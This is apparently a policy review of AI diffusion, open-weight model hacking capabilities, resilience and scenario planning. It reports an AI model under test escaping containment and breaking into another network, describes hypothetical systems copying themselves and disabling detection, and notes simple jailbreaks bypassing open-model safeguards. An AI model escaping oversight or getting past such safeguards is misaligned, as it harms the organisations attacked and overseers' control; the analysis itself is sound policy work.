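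Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discussed one such sale in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which the United Arab Emirates was reportedly going to receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Toner objected that the country is autocratic and puts dissidents on mass trial. She and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought China was in no position to supply the chips, contrary to the argument companies often make that China will make the sale if America refuses. Chinese production can grow, so a government would have to check whether this is still true before each large sale.

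Export sales also help pay for faster development at home. This is mostly a benefit if AI remains a tool, but if AI becomes transformative, it could leave less time for safety research. The exporting government would then also have less freedom to slow down if its allies' hospitals and ministries relied on the service.

### Open-weight release

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists several benefits of releasing a model's weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. But once the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

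Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed models that performed about as well and comparing release dates. Three groups of figures are useful here: AISI's own tests, the series in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and a comparison of general benchmark scores by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source | Ability | Models or date | Lag behind closed models |
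|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for America's Amazon Ergo |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

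AISI's July figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own, it trailed closed models by nearly seven months. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

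Epoch AI's October figure comes from an index that combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 160, between closed models released in March (157) and April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the difference between AISI's range and Epoch AI's is too small to show that the gap widened over the summer.

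Capability has certainly risen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new and better-protected networks as a model Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. If progress speeds up, though, a constant gap in months is less reassuring. At twice the old pace, a six-month gap gives defenders the lead that a year used to give them, but they still have only six months to prepare for attacks that have advanced twice as much.

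Price also affects who can attack. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was much weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with the closed model.

Safeguards on the released models have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to build attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight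 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Chinese developers have taken some precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi's weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Most organisations need much longer than two weeks to update their software. AISI's results for Kimi suggest that removing hacking data has a limited effect, perhaps because a model that programs well can work out much of how to hack.

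Z.ai argues for release on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools and should not depend on a few closed-model companies, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. The Next Web adds that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has used an open model in its own defence, although SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A closed-model company could meet much of Z.ai's concern by giving more small teams access that it could later withdraw, but this would not help teams in countries the company will not serve.

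### The time between first capability and wide availability

Toner calls the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use this time to prepare, because trying to stop the capability from spreading altogether is less realistic and more authoritarian. The open-weight lag roughly measures the buffer, but it can overstate the time defenders have, because they cannot prepare with a model until its developer gives them access.

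Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use such a period. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, so the defenders' head start was a little under five months if the two models are roughly comparable.

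The number of vulnerabilities does not show how much safer anyone became, because it does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones or show how many users have installed the fixes. It is also unclear how many of the flaws a weaker model would have found. In the Epoch AI review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws. If it helped little, the defenders' achievement may owe a good deal to their effort, and other companies could repeat it without a special model.

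How much a head start helps defenders depends on the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Suppose attackers get a capability six months after defenders do. A software supplier takes two months to find a flaw and one month to fix it. A bank that installs the fix within a week is safe almost three months before attackers get the capability. A water company that takes eight months to install it, because it can rarely stop its pumps, is exposed for five months. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects cheap hacking tools to do the most harm to industrial control systems and building equipment, because owners often lose track of this equipment and seldom update it.

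A project that produces thousands of security fixes protects people who install them quickly, but it can expose everyone else. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built successful attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000, although preparing the experiment brought the total above $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

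A badly tested update can do damage of its own. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update without adequate testing or a staged rollout. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Organisations that rush to fix the flaws AI has found run a similar risk, but the longer they test a fix, the longer attackers have to use the flaw.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, has argued that the danger from Mythos was exaggerated. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Lambert saw little public sign of harm and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the argument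 but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word, and expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry changes how it works.

Events so far support Lambert's view that the result would be turbulence rather than collapse, but they are weaker evidence about what an April leak would have done. Defenders had spent almost five months fixing flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared, and an April leak would have given them no such head start. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, since defenders who find more flaws disclose more. A count of successful attacks on hospitals, utilities and other essential services would be more informative.

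### Net benefit instead of speed

Analysts at RAND and elsewhere have described national competition in AI as a "pentathlon" of five races: to develop the most advanced AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market, to use it for military power, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson's main argument is that a country wins by accumulating the largest net benefit from AI over many years, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson reasons that benefits and harms both arrive slowly, so a country that handles accidents well could overtake one that started earlier. Most discussions assume instead that the first country to finish a race wins.

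Jackson describes four futures, all with large benefits. In the first, accidents are small and local. In the second, they are larger or more frequent and cancel out most of the benefit. In the third, damage spreads between firms and countries and slightly exceeds the benefit. In the fourth, damage greatly exceeds the benefit but does not threaten human survival. In an illustration for the second and third futures, a late starter's costs are 5 per cent lower than the leader's, which is enough for it to overtake.

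The table uses invented numbers to apply that 5 per cent to all four futures. In this example, AI yields each country 100 points a year, and the late starter begins three years after the leader.

| Future | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly net benefit | Late starter's yearly net benefit | When the late starter overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
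| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 10 years |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

A small advantage in managing accidents therefore decides the competition only when costs and benefits are nearly equal. In the first future, which is closest to experience so far, an early start matters far more. In the last, a 5 per cent saving hardly helps, and a country would do better not to adopt AI at all if it could avoid damage from other countries' AI. Jackson does not estimate which future is likely or show that any country could achieve the 5 per cent saving, so the argument shows when resilience would matter but not that it will.

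Evidence from deployed AI gives governments a good reason to act while they are still uncertain. Accidents can spread from one firm to another, so a company that pays for better protection may still suffer when a careless supplier fails. Each company therefore has too little reason to pay. Public standards for infrastructure and clear liability rules can correct this in any of the four futures. Resilience also helps before investigators know whether a failure was an accident, a crime or an attack by another state, whereas a government must know that before it can retaliate or negotiate.

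### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Jackson and make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from most people and states. The reasoning behind it, as Toner summarises it, is that AI good enough at programming and science could make mass attacks much easier, and that the world contains enough people who would carry them out.

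Nonproliferation has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons, but it has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes. These efforts were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. By contrast, people can copy a model's weights for almost nothing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

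Chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, but an imperfect one. Chinese companies have produced models that trail the frontier by months, although China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022. Restricting chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a rival can run, but it cannot retrieve weights that are already public. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were telling organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users.

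The two approaches are less opposed than the debate suggests. An adaptation period exists only because somebody withholds a capability for a while. Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and that head start would have ended if someone had stolen the weights in April. A resilience strategy therefore still needs good model security and some delay before open release. Toner and the Knight First Amendment Institute essays reject permanent restriction as a substitute for preparation.

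Biology is the hardest case for relying on resilience. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a country needs months or years to develop a vaccine, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation. Jackson points out that Covid-19 showed both how much a country depends on resilience early in a pandemic and how difficult resilience is to build. AISI warns that its estimates of the open-weight lag apply only to hacking. But if the lag in dangerous biological skills were also about six months, that would be far too short to prepare these defences, and the case for withholding models with those skills from open release would be much stronger than it is for hacking.

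### When nobody can stop the system

Resilience means recovering from harm, which assumes that people are still in charge. An AI system that evades its operators and acts against their wishes could interfere with recovery, for example by copying itself to other machines, disabling the tools that would detect it, or using the communications that emergency services depend on. Jackson sets such cases aside and states that the argument for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

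A containment failure in July 2026 strengthened this objection. According to Booz Allen, an AI model under test found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but slower adoption by businesses would not have prevented it, because the model was in a test, not in wide use. Sarma and colleagues warn that capable AI might speed up its own deployment, in which case governments could not count on the long delays that came with earlier technologies.

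Wide use would still affect what an escaped system could do. If agents already managed the grid and the payment system, the escaped system could seize more, and its operators would lose more by shutting everything down. People would have a better chance of regaining control if networks and power stations were well maintained and could run without AI. Some resilience measures therefore help to prevent a permanent loss of control, but they have to be in place before the escape, and they might not stop a system far more capable than the people defending against it.

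How to divide money between recovery and prevention depends on the chance of an irreversible loss of control. Suppose ordinary AI accidents do 40 points of harm to a country each year, and there is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a loss of control that would do 100,000 points of harm. Halving the harm from accidents would prevent 20 points a year, and reducing the chance of losing control to 0.08 per cent would prevent the same amount on average. If that chance is zero, as it nearly is in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, resilience and ordinary precautions are enough. Someone who thinks it is well above 0.1 per cent should put most of any extra money into model security and research on control, even if accidents get most of the news coverage.

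### The four channels in each future

Whether wide use raises or lowers catastrophic risk depends on which future arrives and, in several cases, on how carefully a government manages the channel. The table compares wide use through each channel with holding that channel back. Confidence is highest for open-weight release of models with dangerous capabilities in a transformative future, because nobody can undo a release and several groups have measured how quickly such models improve. Confidence is lowest for export, where there is hardly any direct evidence about catastrophic risk.

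| Channel | Effect on catastrophic exposure in a tool-AI world | Effect in a transformative future |
|---|---|---|
| Use at home | Probably lowers it, as people find faults early and learn to handle them. Medium confidence | Unclear. Skilled staff and better defences help, but dependence makes shutdown costly and revenue speeds up development. Low confidence |
| Military and infrastructure use | Lowers it in network defence; raises it where AI runs essential services without a fallback. Medium confidence | Raises it, except in network defence, because failures spread quickly and a system that escapes control has more to seize. Medium confidence |
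| Export | Little effect from hosted models; chip sales depend on the buyer. Low confidence | Chip sales probably raise it by putting dangerous development beyond the seller's control, though they also disperse power. Low confidence |
| Open-weight release | Lowers it slightly for models without dangerous capabilities; raises it for strong hacking models until most users have installed fixes. Medium confidence | Raises it for the most capable models, above all those with biological skills. Fairly high confidence |

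## Scenario exercises and expert panels: which policies hold across futures

A government can prepare for an uncertain future by describing several possible futures and asking which policies would make sense in each. This exercise can reveal which belief about the future a policy depends on, which its supporters often leave unstated, but it can't test whether the policy works, because the futures are imaginary.

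### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government. Writing in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden answers to three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, far outpacing people and improving itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", excellent at mathematics, say, but poor at judgement?
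- Can rivals quickly copy a breakthrough, whether by spying, by using leaked weights or by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply?

Two possible answers to each question produce eight worlds. The four with bounded AI correspond roughly to a tool-AI world.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | Main American task |
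|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier race | Superintelligent | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first |
| Unipolar moment | Superintelligent | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead in a way other countries trust |
| All-out proliferation | Superintelligent | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks |
| Fleeting lead | Superintelligent | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to prepare defences and safeguards |
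| Innovation race | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and spread AI at home and abroad |
| Comfortable lead | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Make AI safe and share its gains |
| Diffusion race | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into foreign markets first |
| Ordinary technology | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

### Where policies stop working

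The same policy can help in one world and do harm in another. The next table follows three policies through four of the worlds.

| Policy | Frontier race | Unipolar moment | All-out proliferation | Diffusion race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | As tight as Washington can enforce | Keep computing power and model weights secure | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy time | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |
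| State-led frontier project | Worth considering | Probably unnecessary | Little security value, because rivals copy the results | Little value, because secrecy achieves little |
| Subsidised diffusion abroad | Less important than protecting the frontier | For allies and partners only | Limited, to keep AI from rogue states | Central to foreign policy |

The value of export controls depends mostly on how easily rivals can catch up. When catching up is hard, the controls protect a lead. In a diffusion race, China could get around them by reproducing American technology, and the controls could keep American products out of markets that Washington wants to win.

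The case for a state-led project is the narrowest of the three. Sullivan and Feldman consider one, a "Manhattan Project 2.0", only in the frontier race. Even there, they leave open whether the government should combine the laboratories or let several compete.

Subsidising the spread of AI abroad is most valuable when AI is bounded and easy to copy. The American government might then help pay for data centres in other countries and encourage companies to release safe models openly. If AI were superintelligent, releasing models openly could give rogue states and terrorists capabilities that nobody could take back.

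A minister deciding on chip exports therefore most needs to know how quickly rivals can copy. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months, but this does not settle the question, because a three-month lead means little if AI is bounded and could be decisive if AI is rapidly improving itself. Whether catching up is easy thus depends on how fast the frontier is moving, although the matrix treats the two as separate questions.

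### Base case, worst worlds, hedge

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials first choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each proposal against it. They should then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst worlds, including those they consider unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and the intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another.

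If Washington chooses the diffusion race as its base case, subsidising diffusion abroad and releasing model weights both pass the first test. But a release is permanent and would be dangerous in all-out proliferation, so a sensible hedge is to spread AI through services that American companies host and can withdraw. Export controls look weak in the base case but valuable in a frontier race. Washington might keep them for the most advanced chips, since it can loosen them later. It would not start a state-led project, but it could draft, at little expense, the legal powers that one would need.

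The base case is less likely than its name suggests. If officials gave each of their three answers a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the answers were independent, the base case would have a chance of about 22 per cent. They would need to be almost 80 per cent sure of each answer for the base case to be more likely than not. The future will probably differ from the base case, so the hedges deserve more attention than the order of the steps implies.

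### What the matrix leaves out

Sullivan and Feldman do not estimate how much a policy gains or loses in each world, so a government cannot use their matrix to settle a close decision. With the same 60 per cent confidence in each part of the diffusion race, the frontier race has a chance of just under 10 per cent. If a state-led project gains 100 points in that world and loses 10 in each of the others, it gains about half a point on average. If it loses 15 in each of the others, it loses about four points on average.

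*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race to AGI as a series of games with explicit payoffs. Root finds that when the games include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misaligned systems, conditions could arise for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

American policy can also change which future comes about. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that export controls make catching up harder, and they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. If China detected an American crash programme early, that could also start the race the programme was meant to win. China's intentions are also hard to read, because Beijing might occasionally produce a large model just to provoke Washington into spending heavily on the frontier.

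The matrix has no axis for whether people can control a superintelligent system. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control as a risk within several worlds, but would add an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence is clearly within reach. That seems too late, because reaching the frontier first is a victory only if people can control the system, and a government would need to know whether they can before committing to a race.

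Sullivan and Feldman also define success from an American perspective, which includes prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies, and a continued advantage over China. Other countries would rank the worlds differently. The unipolar moment would give Washington great influence, but Sullivan and Feldman accept that it would make many other governments uneasy. A country that cannot afford a frontier project faces different decisions, such as whose systems to buy and what guarantees to demand in return.

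### The Ottawa workshop

A Canadian exercise did include the question of control. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The participants, about 30 in all, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

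The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that they chose five of these, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. In one, AI stalls. In another, the "Precarious Precipice", AI is very capable and could reach human level at any time. The other three involve rival superintelligences under human control, a single controlled superintelligence, and at least one superintelligence that nobody can control.

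The participants who discussed the stall still expected large effects on national security, because people would keep adopting existing AI. Those who discussed the precipice worried that people would forget how to do the work that had been automated. In the same scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a country that falls behind if it adopts too little AI and becomes fragile if it adopts too much. No country can easily stay at a safe middle level while its competitors keep adopting more AI.

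In the scenario with a single superintelligence, participants named nuclear confrontation as the main danger, since an adversary might attack before the gap in power became too wide. They thought the belief that a rival was close to superintelligence could be enough to cause a conflict.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most of the futures, and "necessary bets", which mainly help in one. They suggest pursuing both at once, because the costs are modest compared with what is at stake. They give no estimate of those costs, and some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them together but cannot carry them out at the same time. For example, they would remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption in a stall, but would agree international limits on the overall level of adoption in the precipice scenario if automation displaced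 people too far from decisions.

The exercise is also weak evidence that extreme futures deserve priority. The organisers selected mostly extreme futures and described them in a background paper that participants received beforehand, so a different selection might have produced different worries.

Scenarios also date quickly. In the 2030 precipice scenario, AI agents complete tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could already complete software tasks of about 12 hours in half of their attempts. The office has had to replace its own scenarios. More than 70 experts helped develop the original set, the UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and chose five futures, including "AI Disappoints", by voting for the most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, officials kept most of the underlying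 uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts what they expected by 2035. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses from April to June 2026, including 237 that covered every section. Respondents used sliders to predict how many actors could build frontier AI and how far countries would share common rules.

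Respondents disagreed sharply about the first question. Fifty-four per cent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 46 per cent expected only two or three. Only 10 per cent answered near the middle of the scale, so the average answer would describe a future that few of them expected. This question is close to Sullivan and Feldman's question about catching up, the issue that matters most for export controls, and a panel this divided gives a minister little guidance on it.

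Even the small majority depends on who replied. Of those who gave their age, 41 per cent were 65 or older, and only 32 per cent of this group expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of people aged 35 to 49. Leaving out the oldest group reverses the result, as about 57 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration. The survey is weak evidence about expectations outside North America, where 84 per cent of respondents were based.

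Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80 per cent rated the chance of coherent global rules below the midpoint, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. These answers probably deserve more weight than their forecasts of AI capability, because 73 per cent rated themselves as at least familiar with international relations, but only 39 per cent with technical developments in AI.

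More than 70 per cent of CFR's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 60 per cent thought it would concentrate frontier capability in fewer hands. If they are right, the best time to draft rules is before an accident, since politicians under pressure may adopt whatever is available. CFR did not ask respondents which rules they would choose.

### Plans built for one future

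Analysts can also start from strategies and work back to the futures that suit them. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents and identified the main difficulties in writing an American strategy. They also described six archetypal strategies and several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation. They consider the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 useful for preserving American advantages in AI, but think it leaves out much of what a national strategy needs. They also think AI's geopolitical effects may take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim. Such a study can clarify the choices, but this one did not test the six strategies in simulated futures, so "no-regret" remains the researchers' judgement.

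Some plans commit much more openly to one future. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) plan mainly for a world in which superintelligence is coming. They fear that a sudden advance could upset the balance of power and start a war, and that AI systems skilled in hacking or virology could help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. Their best-known idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear strategy, in which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also propose keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces.

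Parts of this plan would still be worthwhile in a tool-AI world. Businesses would benefit from a stronger AI industry, and security measures would still be useful because even Open Frontier, the British scenario with slow technical progress, includes serious hacking. The main risk would come from the threat of sabotage. Suppose a state monitors 20 large AI projects in a rival country and, for each project, has a 5 per cent chance per year of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. It should expect an average of one false alarm a year, and in a tool-AI world every alarm would be false. An attack in response could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on, and cause the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

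Other RAND researchers suggest less threatening ways to prepare for the same future. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the companies and infrastructure behind AI more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Even if superintelligence never came, the stronger infrastructure would still be useful against storms, criminals and ordinary failures. But resilience also weakens deterrence by sabotage, because threatening a project is less effective if it can survive an attack. A government would have to decide how much to rely on resilience and how much on deterrence.

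RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* supports the opposite bet. It describes competition with China as a "diffusion marathon" and criticises the common view of it as a sprint to AGI. A plan based on this view would fund AI adoption throughout the economy, which is worthwhile if AI remains a tool. In a frontier race, the same plan could leave the country with many well-run firms but too little protection for the few AI systems that matter most.

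Webster (2025) argues in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that near-term American strategy should align with a single view of AI's future. This has some merit, because a government that divides a small budget among several futures might build nothing large enough to help in any of them. The argument is strongest for indivisible projects such as a state-run frontier laboratory, but weak for evaluation teams and emergency plans, which cost little enough to combine with almost any strategy.

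*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that leaders should prepare for the hardest futures whether or not they expect rapid progress. It notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans, although officials could foresee many of the forces behind them. These examples show that neglected dangers can become real, but not how often, because they leave out the dangers that governments prepared for and never faced.

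### Deciding when to act

Governments also need a way to tell when to use a hedge. Sarma and colleagues would tie security policy to demonstrated capabilities and labour policy to observed effects. For security, they add that officials must also judge whether a new capability shown in tests gives attackers an advantage over defenders in practice. Officials must make that judgement before a model is deployed, which requires access to companies' unreleased systems. When the timing is disputed, Sarma and colleagues would assume the earliest plausible date.

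A government can wait for evidence before setting labour policy only if disruption takes years. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, people could lose their jobs faster than retraining programmes could respond, and comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Support systems take years to set up, so a government should build them now and use employment data to decide when to expand them.

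Sarma and colleagues doubt automatic tripwires partly because people dispute what a threshold means when a model reaches it. Their own signpost, AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, is open to the same dispute. A two-week project takes about 80 hours of work. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of task that leading models could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled roughly every three months. At that pace, models would reach 80 hours by about October 2026. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, they would reach it in about September 2027. The date would be later still if officials required success in nine attempts out of ten instead of one in two.

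Careful definitions would remove some but not all of this ambiguity. A government could also make the tripwire require a decision instead of a particular response. Once an evaluator reported the named result, the minister would have a month to act or explain publicly why no action was necessary. That would leave room for unforeseen circumstances and make the warning harder to ignore.

AI companies already use similar rules, known as "if-then commitments", under which a dangerous capability is supposed to trigger specific safety measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that their published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. For example, METR had doubts about whether Anthropic's July 2026 models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. For these commitments to protect the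 public, a government needs its own way to check them.

### What a state must be able to do

Defence planners have long used capability-based planning, in which they work out what a government would have to be able to do in a crisis, however likely that crisis is. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without agreeing on when such a model will exist.

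The August 2026 pilot applied this idea to four types of AI emergency. Within each type, the researchers varied three features of the crisis, such as whether someone intended the harm. They defined each capability as an action with a target, for example containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects. The full version would pair 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, so anyone who rated them all would make 1,820 judgements.

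The researchers rated 13 capabilities and judged that governments would usually need to prepare 12 of them in advance. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber emergencies than when AI escaped control or helped someone seize power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. A government that prepares most of the capabilities needed for this kind of crisis may therefore gain much less than it expects.

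Results of this kind depend on which scenarios the planners include. In the 2000s, American emergency planners derived their list of necessary capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list therefore favoured counterterrorism, and it continued to shape planning long after the threats had changed. The AI pilot could have a similar bias. Each of its scenarios fits at least two of the five British futures, but the set as a whole fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The researchers gave every scenario equal weight to avoid forecasting, and they accept that their choice of scenarios therefore determines how much each future counts.

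They recommend two inexpensive steps that do not depend on the exact ratings: deciding in advance which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and checking whether the government has working relationships with the AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it would need. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had to build these relationships during the emergency.

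### The measures that recur

Several measures appear in exercises that used quite different methods. Most of them are also in Winter and Bullock's programme.

| Measure | Who recommends it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and systems to track AI capabilities | Sullivan and Feldman; Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Sarma and colleagues | Whether a warning should lead to action or only to a review |
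| Defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens | Sullivan and Feldman; Cass-Beggs and da Mota | How much to spend, and who should pay |
| Emergency plans written in advance | Sullivan and Feldman; Cass-Beggs and da Mota; *Capability-Based Planning* | Which emergencies to plan for first |
| International cooperation | All four | Whether to include rivals, and on what terms |
| Systems to support displaced workers | Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Sarma and colleagues | How generous they should be |

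Some of the agreement is only on wording. "International cooperation" can mean sharing test results with allies, coordinating with other governments in an emergency, or agreeing with China to stop building superintelligence, so a government could support the phrase and still oppose most of the specific proposals. The measures that experts agree on also tend to be cheap or vaguely specified, so the list gives little help with expensive choices such as a licensing regime. Even model security is not equally useful in every scenario. Sullivan and Feldman think secrecy would bring little return in a diffusion race.

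Experts who share sources and colleagues are likely to share mistakes. Many of these studies come from RAND, and Sarma and colleagues thank Jackson, Chorev and Predd for their feedback. They warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, which can push their forecasts in the same direction. In Ottawa, participants worked from a background paper that drew on much of the same literature.

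Adding more experts from the same circles improves an estimate very little, because their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then by a standard statistical formula the average view of *n* experts is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a workshop of 30 people is about as reliable as 3.1 independent experts, and a survey of 362 is about as reliable as 3.3.

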